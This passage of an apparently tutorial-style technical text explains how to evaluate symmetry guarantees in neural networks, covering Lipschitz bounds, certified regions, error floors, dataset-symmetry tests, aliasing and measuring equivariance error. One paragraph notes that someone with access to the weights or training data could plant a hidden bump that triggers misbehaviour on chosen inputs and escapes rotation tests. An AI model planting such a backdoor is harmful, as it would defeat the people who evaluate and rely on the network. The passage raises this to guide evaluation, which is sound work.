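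|f(h·x) − f(x)| = |f(h·x) − f(g·x)| ≤ L‖h·x − g·x‖.

This holds for every g, so the evaluator can choose the one that brings g·x closest to h·x. The output then changes by at most L times the distance from h·x to the orbit of x.

If the architecture encodes only quarter turns, a 45-degree turn moves a point at distance 5 from the origin to midway between two points of its orbit, each 2 × 5 × sin(22.5°) = 3.83 away. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 0.1, the output can therefore change by at most 0.38. Encoding 45-degree steps covers that turn exactly. The worst turn is then 22.5 degrees, which leaves the point 1.95 from the nearest points of its orbit.

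| Encoded rotations | Largest distance from the orbit, any turn | Largest change in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.00 |
| 90-degree steps | 3.83 | 0.38 |
| 45-degree steps | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 1-degree steps | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Encoding quarter turns doesn't improve the bound for the 45-degree turn, since the turned point is 3.83 from where it started anyway. It helps with larger turns. A 135-degree turn moves the point 9.24 from where it started but leaves it only 3.83 from the orbit.

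Whether a bound of 0.38 is small enough depends on the decision. Suppose the network raises an alarm when its score exceeds 0.5. If the score at x is 0.9, no turn can cancel the alarm. If the score is 0.7, the evaluator could not rule out a cancelled alarm with quarter turns alone. Encoding 45-degree steps would be only just enough, because the unrounded bound is 0.195 and the margin is 0.2.

No tighter bound follows from the invariance and L alone. The function L·d(z), where d(z) is now the distance from z to the orbit of x, is invariant, has slope at most L, and changes by exactly the amount the bound allows. The bound also restricts the earlier counterexample, which needs a slope of 0.4 to raise the score by 0.8 over a distance of 2. If L = 0.1, the score can rise by at most 0.2 over that distance, so the network's score at (6, 8) can be at most 0.3.

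Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, call the distance to the orbit the action-induced distance. They show that it is the largest measure of difference that ignores the encoded transformations and never exceeds the ordinary distance. For an equivariant network, they compare outputs after undoing the transformation. For example, a path predicted from drone footage should rotate when the drone rotates, so the network passes if the new path, after being rotated back, is close to the original path.

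The evaluator still has to find L, which is difficult for a large network. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) shows that, for an equivariant classifier, the margin between the leading class and its rival is the same at every point of an orbit, and so is the margin's Lipschitz constant. A constant found near one input therefore also holds near its transformed copies. However, the paper relies on CLEVER, which estimates such constants from sampled gradients, and a bound based on an estimate of L is not proven. A value of L that holds only near x also cannot be used for a new input outside that neighbourhood.

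### Extending a certified region along its orbits

For a classifier f, whose final answer is a label rather than a number, the usual starting point is a certified region, a set B of inputs around x that provably all get the same label. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) shows how to enlarge this region when f is invariant under a group. Every transformed copy of an input in B also gets that label. Such a copy has the form t·z, with z in B and t in the group, so invariance gives f(t·z) = f(z), and the certificate already fixes f(z).

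To apply this orbit-based certificate when B is a ball around x, the evaluator uses the encoded transformations to bring the new input as close to x as possible, then checks whether the remaining distance is below the certified radius. For shifts, the best alignment subtracts the average displacement. For rotations, a standard matrix calculation finds the best angle. For relabelled graphs, finding the best match can be intractable, but Schuchardt and colleagues note that an ordinary certificate for an equivariant model already covers every relabelling of the graphs in its region, so the evaluator can rely on the guarantee without finding the match.

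Suppose an input consists of two points on a line, at 0 and 1, and has a certificate with radius 0.5. (One way to obtain a radius is to add random noise to the input many times and count the answers.) Stretching by a factor s moves the points to 0 and s, a displacement of (0, s − 1) with length s − 1. Without any symmetry, the certificate covers stretches by a factor of less than 1.5.

Suppose the classifier is also invariant to shifts. A stretch of 1.6 puts the points at 0 and 1.6, which is 0.6 from the original and outside the certified region. But shifting both points back by 0.3 gives −0.3 and 1.3, which is only √(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.42 from the original, so the classifier must give the same answer. For a stretch of s, the best shift reduces the distance from s − 1 to (s − 1)/√2, which stays below 0.5 up to a stretch of about 1.71.

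The encoded shifts have therefore widened the guarantee for stretching, which nobody encoded. The size of the gain depends on where the points are:

| Positions | Stretch limit, no symmetry | Stretch limit, shifts encoded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 10 and 11 | 1.03 | 1.71 |

Stretching about zero shifts the pair as a whole and also moves the two points farther apart. Shift invariance cancels the shift but not the added separation, so every entry in the last column is the same. Encoding rotations would not help in this way, because a pure stretch contains no rotation to remove.

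Schuchardt and Günnemann also derive the best possible certificate by finding the worst case among all invariant classifiers that give the observed answer at least as often under random noise as the real one does. For shifts, this certificate is the same as the orbit-based one, which therefore cannot be improved without further knowledge about the classifier. For rotations, it is strictly stronger, and it can extend to pure stretches. In one calculation, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a classifier that gives its answer 80% of the time, this certificate covered stretches that moved the input by up to 0.73, compared with 0.4 for the orbit-based one.

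That input had a length of only 0.01, far below the noise level. The handwritten digits and three-dimensional models in the experiments had average lengths of 10.67 and 19.17, and the classifiers stayed reasonably accurate only when the noise was much smaller than this. When these inputs were perturbed at random and then rotated by up to 10 degrees, the stronger certificate covered none that the orbit-based one missed. A certificate that ignored the symmetry covered almost nothing once the rotation reached 2 degrees, while the orbit-based coverage hardly changed with the angle. An evaluator can therefore use the simpler orbit-based method with little loss. As in the example above, adding shift invariance to rotation-invariant digit classifiers increased the range of rescalings that the certificates covered.

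### Tubes around points and tubes around orbits

*Certified World Models* describes the thin region mentioned earlier, where an unconstrained model can be certified, as a tube of width ε/L around the training data. An equivariant model can be certified on whole orbits. Here ε is the error the evaluator will tolerate, and L limits how fast the correct answer can change, not the network's output.

At an input a distance D from the nearest training input, the highest and lowest possible correct answers consistent with L and the training data can differ by 2LD. Whatever the model predicts, one of them is at least LD away, so an error of at most ε can be guaranteed only if D is at most ε/L. A larger network doesn't change this. With one training input at (3, 4), L = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the tube has radius 1. The rotated point (5, 0) is 4.47 away, so it lies outside the tube. An equivariant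 model that is exact at (3, 4) is also exact at (5, 0).

The width ε/L is right for a single training input, or when all the training answers are equal, but otherwise several examples together can determine the correct answer beyond the tube. Suppose, again with L = 0.1, that the correct answer is 0 at one input and 0.1 at another input one unit away. The answer halfway between them must then be 0.05, although that point is 0.5 from either input.

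The comparison also assumes that the correct answer has the symmetry when the model is equivariant, but allows it to lack the symmetry when the model is unconstrained. If the correct answer lacks the symmetry, an equivariant model has no guarantee on the rest of the orbit either. The result therefore shows the value of knowing that the task has a symmetry and building it in. It does not show that unconstrained networks go wrong outside the tube.

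The equivariant model also has a tube for a transformation that nobody encoded, by the distance argument above, but this tube surrounds orbits instead of points. With rotations encoded and the same numbers, the tube around (3, 4) becomes a ring between distances 4 and 6 from the origin. The ring is much larger than the original tube, but stretching (3, 4) directly away from the origin moves it out of either region after one unit.

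Statistical guarantees have the same limit. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) uses held-out data to set an error band that contains the true error at a chosen rate. Equivariance extends the band along each calibrated orbit without fresh data or an assumption about smoothness. An unconstrained model can have a band too, but it needs one or the other wherever the developer has not calibrated it. An equivariant model also needs one or the other on a new orbit.

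### What a network could do and what it does

It is often reasonable to predict that ordinary training won't produce the freakish bumps that a network could have. For example, Patel and Soltanalian trained a graph network on graphs with 8 nodes, and its accuracy fell only from 99.97% to 95.48% on graphs with 24, even though its architecture does not encode this change of size. But *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026), which reports some loss of accuracy beyond the training range, acknowledges that there is no theory yet of how far a learned symmetry extends.

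Ordinary functions can also disagree in this way. Suppose a rotation-invariant network must output 3 at distance 3 from the origin and 5 at distance 5. If ρ is the distance, both ρ and ρ + 0.1(ρ − 3)(ρ − 5) fit. Both are smooth, and a network could plausibly learn either, but at distance 10 the first gives 10 and the second gives 13.5.

The proof shows that rotation invariance and accuracy on the scans in the test set do not guarantee that a network will handle stretched scans. Both f and f* have these two properties, but only one of them need handle stretched scans. A developer who argues from these properties has to add something that distinguishes f from f*, such as a bound on L, a test on stretched scans, or a theorem about what the training procedure finds.

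The likelihood of a bump also depends on who built the network. Someone who can edit the weights or the training data might add one on purpose, so that the network misbehaves on a kind of input only they plan to use. Rotating the test set would never reveal the bump, because the altered network is just as invariant to rotation as an unaltered one.

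## Check that the symmetry belongs to the task and to the data

An architecture can have a symmetry that its task lacks. A network that must give every image and its upside-down copy the same label cannot learn to tell a printed 6 from a printed 9. The constant-error theorem assumes that the task has the symmetry too, so an evaluator who relies on the theorem has to check that assumption. The evaluator should also check whether the transformed inputs occur in the data, because this affects what a test score means.

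### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, classify each pair of an input x and an encoded transformation g, where x is an input that occurs in use:

- The equivariance is **correct** if g·x also occurs and its correct answer is the one the symmetry requires. For an invariant network, this is the same answer as for x.
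- It is **incorrect** if g·x also occurs but its correct answer is a different one.
- It is **extrinsic** if g·x never occurs.

A single task can contain all three. Rotating printed digits by 180 degrees leaves a 0 as a 0 (correct), turns a 6 into a 9 (incorrect) and turns a 4 into a shape that is not a digit (extrinsic).

These definitions assume that the same inputs occur in training and in use, but an evaluator worried about distribution shift can't assume this. Suppose a network is invariant to half turns and every arrow in its training data points left. The symmetry is extrinsic and does no harm. If a right-pointing arrow appears after deployment, the symmetry becomes incorrect, and the network will classify the arrow as pointing left. The evaluator can't detect this problem in advance from the training data, so someone who knows the task has to decide the correct answer for each transformed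 input that might plausibly turn up.

### The error floor

An invariant classifier gives one label to a whole orbit. If the inputs on that orbit have several correct labels, the classifier can be right about only one of them, and it does best by choosing the most common. Its error on the orbit is therefore at least the combined probability of all the other labels. Adding up the orbits gives

error ≥ Σ [P(orbit) − P(most common label on that orbit)].

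Wang, Zhu and colleagues also prove this for continuous inputs, with an integral in place of the sum. A sufficiently flexible invariant network can reach the floor but not go below it.

Suppose the ten digits are equally common, a 6 turned upside down is exactly a 9, and each 6 is as common as the 9 it turns into. A classifier that is invariant to this rotation gives both the same label, so it must get at least one of them wrong. The two digits make up 20% of the inputs, so the error is at least 10%. The other eight digits don't raise this lower bound.

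The error floor can be low even when the errors are serious. If 6s made up 19% of the inputs and 9s only 1%, the floor would be 1%, but a classifier that reached it would misread every 9. If the 9s stood for a rare hazard, a developer could report 99% accuracy for a network that never detects it.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a network invariant to quarter turns and mirror flips, and compared its accuracy with an unconstrained network's.

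| Digits | Unconstrained | Invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Printed, all | 96.62% | 92.50% |
| Printed 6 | 94.93% | 63.08% |
| Printed 9 | 96.13% | 76.17% |
| Handwritten, all | 98.21% | 96.15% |
| Handwritten 2 | 98.62% | 91.84% |
| Handwritten 5 | 98.47% | 95.04% |

On printed digits, the invariant network's error was 7.5%, below the supposed floor of 10%. This is probably because an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts, so the two are on different orbits. The theorem still holds, but the 10% floor depended on the false assumption that the digits match exactly.

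The handwritten-digit results also show that a mirror flip can make a 2 look like a 5, and that a quarter turn followed by a flip can make a 4 look like a 7. A developer thinking only about 6 and 9 would miss both pairs. The evaluator has to consider every transformation in the group, including combinations that nobody had a reason to want.

A similar lower bound on error applies when the output is a number. An invariant network does best on an orbit by outputting the average of the correct answers, so its mean squared error is at least their variance. Suppose the correct steering angle is 10 degrees to the right in one road scene and 10 degrees to the left in its mirror image, and both scenes are equally common. An invariant network does best by steering straight ahead, with a squared error of 100. An equivariant network, whose output flips with the scene, can be right in both scenes.

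But mirroring a scene does not mirror the traffic rules. If the correct angle in the mirrored scene is 4 degrees to the left rather than 10, the equivariant network's best output is 7 degrees each way, and its mean squared error over the two scenes is at least 9.

### Hazards in what the network ignores

An invariant network cannot detect a hazard if the only sign of it is a change the network is invariant to. Suppose a camera system in a factory crops the image of each worker and passes it to a rotation-invariant network, which should raise an alarm if the worker has collapsed. If the image of someone lying stiffly on the floor matches the image of someone standing, rotated by 90 degrees, the network must give both the same output. Adding examples of collapsed workers to the training data will not help, and neither will a separate monitor that reads only the network's invariant output.

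Tests may not reveal the problem, because if nobody collapsed while the developer was collecting data, the symmetry is extrinsic on that data and the calculated error floor is zero. The evaluator should therefore start by listing the hazards and check, for each one, whether an encoded transformation could turn a safe input into a dangerous one.

If a transformation in the group could change the correct answer, the developer can encode a smaller group that excludes it or give the network the missing information. For example, a network that detects collapsed workers could receive the direction of gravity along with the image. Rotating the image and the gravity direction together doesn't change whether the worker has collapsed, so the network can safely be invariant to that joint rotation. Rotating only the worker changes their orientation relative to gravity, and the network can then give a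 different answer.

### Networks that learn to ignore too much

Networks can also become too invariant during training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied large changes to an input that leave the network's answer the same when it should change. Most earlier research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network, had concerned tiny changes that wrongly alter the answer.

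Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can also run backwards, so it loses no information before its final step. That step computes the class probabilities from 1,000 of the numbers that represent the image and discards the rest. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the discarded numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. An attack on ResNet152, a standard network that does not run backwards, had nearly the same effect. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that bears on it.

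A certificate can make excessive invariance look like robustness. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a digit classifier that was proven to keep the correct label for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered images within this limit so that people would see a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and only 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid because the classifier did keep its original label, but the limit allowed changes large enough to turn a 3 into a 5.

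Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance measure that always puts inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task. An evaluator therefore can't expect a general formula to determine which changes preserve the label, and may have to ask people.

Later work found similar mismatches between networks and people. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments by Feather and colleagues (2023), who generated images that a chosen layer of a network could not distinguish from a natural image. For deep layers, the images looked like noise to people, who identified them at close to chance. Training on adversarial examples helped more than the other remedies tested, but did not close the gap. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found that other networks could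 still recognise such images when they came from a ResNet50 made robust to small perturbations, but recognition fell sharply when they came from the late layers of standard networks. This comparison measured recognition by networks rather than people, so it does not show that the robust network has the same invariances as people.

### Test whether the dataset is symmetric

The dataset may lack the symmetry even if the correct answers have it. For example, a coffee mug on its side is still a mug, but photographs nearly always show mugs upright. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) propose a test for this in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*. The evaluator splits the dataset at random into two halves and applies a random transformation from the group to each input in one half. The evaluator then trains a small network to predict which half an input came from, and measures its accuracy on held-out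 inputs. If the dataset is symmetric, the transformations don't change the distribution of inputs, so no network can do better than 50% on average.

The best possible score is easy to calculate for an image that can appear in four poses, each a quarter turn apart. In the transformed half, each pose has a probability of 1/4. In the original half, the poses have probabilities θ₁ to θ₄. For each pose, the best guess is the half in which it is more common, and this guess is wrong whenever the image came from the other half. Since each half supplies half the images, the best accuracy is

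1 − ½[min(¼, θ₁) + min(¼, θ₂) + min(¼, θ₃) + min(¼, θ₄)].

| Poses in the original data | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| All four equally common | 0.500 |
| 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% | 0.725 |
| Two equally common, the others absent | 0.750 |
| Only one | 0.875 |

The last figure is below 1 because a quarter of the transformed images end up in the original pose. With a continuous group, the chance of this is zero, so the maximum is 1.

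A score well above 0.5 on enough held-out inputs is strong evidence that the dataset is asymmetric. A score near 0.5 is weaker evidence that it is symmetric, since the small network may have had too little data or missed a subtle pattern. The test does not use labels, so it cannot show whether a symmetry is correct or incorrect.

Lawrence and colleagues found strong asymmetry in several widely used datasets. Handwritten digits scored 86.9% for quarter turns, close to the maximum of 87.5%. QM9, a collection of about 133,000 small molecules, scored 98.3% for rotations in space, probably because the software that generated the molecular shapes aligns them by default. ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 computer models of everyday objects, scored 94% in one measurement and 97% in another. The objects are already aligned in the version most researchers use.

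Test scores on an aligned dataset can mislead an evaluator. On the original ModelNet40 test set, an ordinary network was 78.1% accurate and an equivariant one 60.1%. When the test objects were randomly oriented, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 16.9%, whereas the equivariant network's should stay at 60.1%. In a mix of aligned and randomly oriented objects, the equivariant network is more accurate on average once more than about 30% are randomly oriented. An evaluator therefore needs to know how objects will be oriented in use.

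Alignment in the training data, by contrast, cannot bias an exactly equivariant network. Lawrence and colleagues prove that, if the loss respects the symmetry, gradient descent from the same starting weights produces the same final weights even when we rotate each training example and its correct answer together, using a different rotation for each example. This explains why the equivariant network did worse on the aligned objects, since it couldn't learn anything from their orientation.

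Yet on QM9, which is just as strongly aligned, equivariance usually helped or did little harm, even on the original test set. It more than halved the error in predicting the size of a molecule's dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly its charge is spread. Lawrence and colleagues offer two explanations:

- **Orientation says little about the answer.** They tried to predict each label from the object's orientation alone. On ModelNet40, this gave an accuracy of 12.5%, against 8.9% after random rotation, so orientation contained a clue to the category. On QM9, random rotation made the predictions only 2% to 5% worse, so an equivariant network gives up very little.
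- **Small parts are less aligned than whole molecules.** When they applied the dataset test to small neighbourhoods of atoms from QM9, the score fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. The same group of atoms appears in many orientations within the aligned molecules, so a network that handles all of them alike may learn faster. They present this as a hypothesis, because the test doesn't establish the cause.

They also disagree with Wang, Zhu and colleagues about the digits, treating 6 and 9 as different shapes that merely look similar, so that the asymmetry belongs to the data and not to the task. This is reasonable for handwriting, where the invariant network still got about 94% of 6s and 95% of 9s right. But in a font where an upside-down 6 is exactly a 9, the network cannot tell them apart, and the error floor applies.

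### When a loosely fitting symmetry helps

Robotics provides evidence against insisting on an exact fit. Suppose a robot picks up blocks that it sees through a camera mounted at an angle. Turning the blocks on the table does not simply rotate the image, because the perspective changes too. A developer can easily encode rotations of the image, but this symmetry is extrinsic, because a rotated image shows a tilted table, a view the camera never produces.

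An equivariant network can still help. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, tested one on five simulated manipulation tasks, and it outperformed all four alternatives. They then tilted the camera from 90 degrees (straight down) to 15 degrees. The equivariant network's performance declined, especially below 30 degrees, while an ordinary network's stayed mostly the same.

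They also showed what happens when the symmetry is incorrect. Each input was a pair of images of three toy ducks, and the network had to identify which of eight rotations turned the first scene into the second. With an angled camera and several other distortions, the invariant network did better than an ordinary one, especially when there were few training examples. In another version, the correct answer was reversed whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Rotating the whole scene can swap left and right, so a single orbit contained both answers. Two of the eight rotations, 0 and 180 degrees, are the same in either direction, but for the other six the invariant network could be right only half the time, so its accuracy could be at most 2/8 + ½ × 6/8 = 62.5%. Its measured accuracy matched this limit, and the ordinary network did better.

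An extrinsic symmetry imposes no such limit, because no two inputs that occur in use are on the same orbit with conflicting answers, but it can still make a task harder. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had a simulated robot push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, using a network whose actions had to flip whenever the scene did. This network could tell left from right only by a complicated pattern in the shades of grey on the two sides of the workspace. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

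These cases seem to differ in whether the symmetry discards information the task needs. The block-picking robot needs little information about the orientation of the image, and rotating the image is close enough to rotating the blocks that the robot can reuse what it has learned. The sorting task, however, depended on distinguishing left from right. Wang, Zhu and colleagues do not offer a general theory of when extrinsic symmetry helps, so a developer has to compare networks with and without the symmetry on data like those expected in use.

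When an extrinsic symmetry improves performance, the improvement is an empirical result and does not imply the constant-error guarantee. If the camera is angled, the guarantee covers rotated images, which the robot never sees, but not the rotated blocks it does see. The guarantee also covers rotated blocks if the camera points straight down and nothing else in view, such as the robot's arm, breaks the symmetry.

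## Check that the trained network has the invariance it was built to have

A network may lack a symmetry even when the task has it. In theory, an image network that uses convolutions and then averages over all positions is invariant to shifts. Azulay and Weiss tested this on six standard networks in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (first appeared in 2018). They shifted 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, by one pixel. In some set-ups the network's top label changed for nearly 30% of them, although people could not see the shift.

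In one of these set-ups, two copies of ResNet50 from different software packages changed their label for 20% and 29% of the photographs. If the architecture had guaranteed the invariance, both figures would have been zero. The theorem about convolutions is correct, but it doesn't cover every step in a working network.

### A one-pixel shift through a stride-two layer

Most image networks save computation by keeping only every second value at several points, which is called a stride of two. The table shows what this does to a row of seven pixels with one bright pixel in fourth place, and to a copy with the bright pixel moved to third place. It shows both rows first without a blur and then with one, using Azulay and Weiss's example for the blur.

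| Step | Bright pixel fourth | Bright pixel third | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Keep every second value | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Or blur the input first (weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1) | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Keep every second blurred value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Subtract 5 and set negative values to 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |

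Without the blur, the bright pixel disappears from one row and remains in the other, so no later averaging can make the outputs agree. This is an example of aliasing, in which detail too fine for the sampling rate shows up as a false, coarser pattern. Avoiding it requires at least two samples per cycle of the finest detail. For example, a pattern that repeats 7 times across 10 samples looks like one that repeats 3 times, and when the real pattern moves right, the false one moves left.

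Blurring removes the fine detail, so the sums agree after sampling. The last step, a common type of nonlinear layer, makes them differ again. (Azulay and Weiss give the final sum as 6, which is correct if values above 5 pass through unchanged, but the sums differ either way.) Applied to the full blurred row, this step would turn the smooth bump back into a single spike, and keeping every second value of a spike caused the original problem. Blurring before each stride therefore helps but does not guarantee invariance. When Azulay and Weiss tested networks with such blurs, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the labels for photographs shrunk onto a larger background.

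A shift of two pixels would have caused no trouble here, because it moves the sampled row by exactly one place. But the strides of successive layers multiply. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, they multiply to 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is sure to leave the output unchanged. Azulay and Weiss also trained a network without strides on the small CIFAR10 photographs. It was exactly invariant to shifts, even for shrunken images unlike its training data, and about as accurate as a similar network with strides. They thought this approach would take too much computation for large images.

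A cheaper repair, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), looks at both sets of alternate values and keeps the one with the larger response. In the example, it keeps 1 6 1 for both blurred rows, so the outputs agree. A half-pixel shift puts the peak between the two sets and can break the agreement. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports how often random shifts left the label unchanged for three versions of a small vision transformer, a transformer that processes an image as a set of patches:

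| Version | Whole-pixel shifts | Half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| APS | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Redesigned to avoid aliasing | 99.2% | 98.7% |

A tester who used only whole-pixel shifts would prefer APS, but objects in front of a camera do not move in whole pixels. Recent convolutional networks are still sensitive to shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that averaging over all positions reduced the average relative loss under shifts on ImageNet from 0.09 to 0.05, and attributes the remaining sensitivity to sampling in the pooling layers.

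### Image borders

The shifts in *Alias-Free ViT* wrap around, so pixels that leave on the right come back on the left. When a real camera turns slightly, one column of the scene leaves the picture and a new one enters. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated this by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel image. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed inside every crop, and counted a photograph as a success only if no allowed shift changed the result.

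They tested AFC, a convolutional network that is completely invariant to wrap-around shifts, alongside DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, whose developers relied on very large training sets. They checked the label, and also checked the internal representation by using it to find the most similar of 1,300 other images in the same class.

| Network | Same label, shifts up to 1 pixel | Same nearest image, up to 1 pixel | Same label, up to 9 pixels |
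|---|---|---|---|
| AFC | 97.3% | 89.8% | 87.7% |
| DINOv2 | 93.5% | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 85.4% | 57.0% | 65.3% |
| ResNet50 | 86.5% | 46.3% | 69.8% |

Shifman and Weiss's headline failure rates, 11% for AFC and about 40% for the large-scale models, come from the nearest-image test. The predicted label changes much less often, so an evaluator should ask which output the rest of the system uses. AFC did best on every measure in the table, but its guarantee did not carry over to camera movements. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only wrap-around shifts. A camera movement brings in a new column from outside the original picture, so no rule that takes only the picture as input could produce it.

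Shifman and Weiss propose a repair that allows for this. A fixed formula scores every smaller crop of the image, and the network classifies only the crop with the highest score. If the image shifts slightly, the same crop usually wins again. Suppose the image is n pixels wide, the crop is k pixels wide, and the winner is equally likely to be anywhere. The chance that some shift of up to Δ pixels changes the output is then at most

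1 − [(n − k + 1 − 2Δ)/(n − k + 1 + 2Δ)]².

For n = 256, k = 150 and Δ = 1, this is 1 − (105/109)², or about 7%. With 140-pixel crops of 224-pixel images, the proven success rate is 91% for one pixel but only 42% for nine. In practice, the method raised DINOv2's one-pixel figure for labels to nearly 99% but reduced its accuracy from 84.1% to about 82.5%. The bound is an average over images, so it doesn't certify any individual image.

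Image borders can also break a convolution's translation equivariance inside the network. Near the edge, a filter needs values from beyond the image, and developers usually supply zeros, which is called padding. On a uniformly white image where every pixel is 1, a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels gives 1 in the middle and 2/3 at the edge, so later layers can use the difference to locate the edge. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) lists border effects and pooling among the known reasons why networks are less equivariant than their designers intended.

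Canonicalisation has a similar weakness. One method moves each object's centre of brightness to the origin. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) notes that this assumes an unlimited image surrounded by zeros. Suppose a bar covers pixels 8, 9 and 10 of a row that ends at 10. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, only two of its pixels remain visible, so its measured centre moves only from 9 to 9.5. The method then corrects for a shift of half a pixel instead of one.

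### Interpolation, preprocessing and rounding

Shifting an image by half a pixel, or rotating it by 45 degrees, requires values between the pixels, so software must interpolate. A simple method averages neighbouring pixels. A half-pixel shift to the right then turns the row 0 1 0 0 into 0 ½ ½ 0, and a second one gives 0 ¼ ½ ¼. Two half-pixel shifts should equal one whole-pixel shift, which gives 0 0 1 0. Part of a measured error can therefore come from the test's own transformations. Whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns of a square image need no interpolation, so an evaluator can use them as a control.

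Preprocessing can turn an encoded transformation into one that the network doesn't handle exactly. If the system reduces a 448-pixel photograph to 224 pixels, a one-pixel shift of the photograph reaches the network as a half-pixel shift.

Computers also round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Averaging over a group adds the same numbers in a different order for each transformed input, so even a correct implementation can have a tiny error. To check whether rounding is responsible, the evaluator can repeat the calculation with more digits. Rounding error will almost disappear, whereas errors from aliasing or borders will stay the same.

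### Measure the equivariance error

1. Run the complete system, with the preprocessing and number format it will have in use.
2. Draw transformations at random from the whole encoded group, including small and fractional ones. Run the control transformations separately.
3. Measure the equivariance error for each input, and record the average gap, the largest gap and the number of changed decisions.
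4. Do this with several sets of random weights, then with the trained weights. An encoded invariance has to hold for both.
5. Repeat the measurement on inputs unlike the training data.

An average measure of invariance can hide a serious failure. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, by Kvinge and colleagues, defines a measure that, for a network meant to be invariant, is the average distance between the outputs on an input's transformed copies and the mean of those outputs. If a network scores an image 0.9 in three orientations and 0.1 in the fourth, the mean is 0.7 and the measure is 0.3. A system that raises an alarm only above 0.5 would raise no alarm for the fourth orientation.

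A small gap is also weak evidence of invariance if the network barely responds to its input. Kvinge and colleagues found that rotation changed the class probabilities of untrained networks less than those of trained networks with built-in rotations, and suspected that the untrained ones were insensitive to their input. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the gap by the typical difference between outputs for unrelated inputs. If rotating an image changes the score by 0.001 and replacing it with an unrelated image changes the score by the same amount, the ratio is 1 and the network has shown no useful invariance.

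Comparisons of inner layers can also mislead if they use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. Many studies use it, but Bruintjes and colleagues show that it depends on the average level of the numbers. The lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 10 to every entry raises it to 0.995, although the patterns are still opposite. Correlation subtracts each list's average first, so it is −1 in both cases.

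The error the test should tolerate depends on whether the developer claims exact or approximate invariance. If the claim is exact, the test should allow only rounding error. In the experiments in *Certified World Models*, exactly equivariant models reached the limit of machine precision, while a model trained with augmentation never got below an error of about 0.0001. If the claim is approximate, the evaluator can choose the tolerance based on how much error the decision can absorb. With a tolerance of 0.05, the claim can cover only inputs whose score is more than 0.05 from the alarm threshold. The claim is still statistical, because the test covers only a sample of transformations.

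### The Lie derivative as a local test

For continuous transformations, an evaluator can measure how fast the error starts to grow as the transformation increases from zero. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) does this by transforming the input by a small amount t, running the network, undoing the transformation on the output, and taking the derivative of the result at t = 0. The paper's local equivariance error is the squared length of this derivative, averaged over the data and divided by the number of outputs.

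The function x² + y² is invariant to rotation. Suppose training produced x² + 1.1y² instead. A rotation by a small angle t moves (x, y) to about (x − ty, y + tx), so the output's derivative with respect to t is −y × 2x + x × 2.2y = 0.2xy. At (3, 4) this is 2.4 per radian, and a one-degree turn changes the output by about 0.04. At (5, 0), which lies on the same circle, the derivative is zero even though the function is not invariant. An evaluator therefore has to test each input at several rotations, not only in its usual orientation.

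If the derivative is zero at every input and for every basic direction of the group, the network is equivariant under all transformations that can be reached continuously from the identity. These include rotations but not reflections or reorderings, which the evaluator has to test directly.

The derivative also helps identify which layers cause the error. By the chain rule, the total error is the sum of each layer's error after the later layers have magnified or reduced it. In convolutional networks, Gruver and colleagues traced much of the shift error to downsampling and nonlinear layers. In vision transformers, the largest share came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches. They also found that tests with whole-pixel shifts missed the nonlinear layers' contribution entirely.

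### Built-in and learned invariance on unfamiliar inputs

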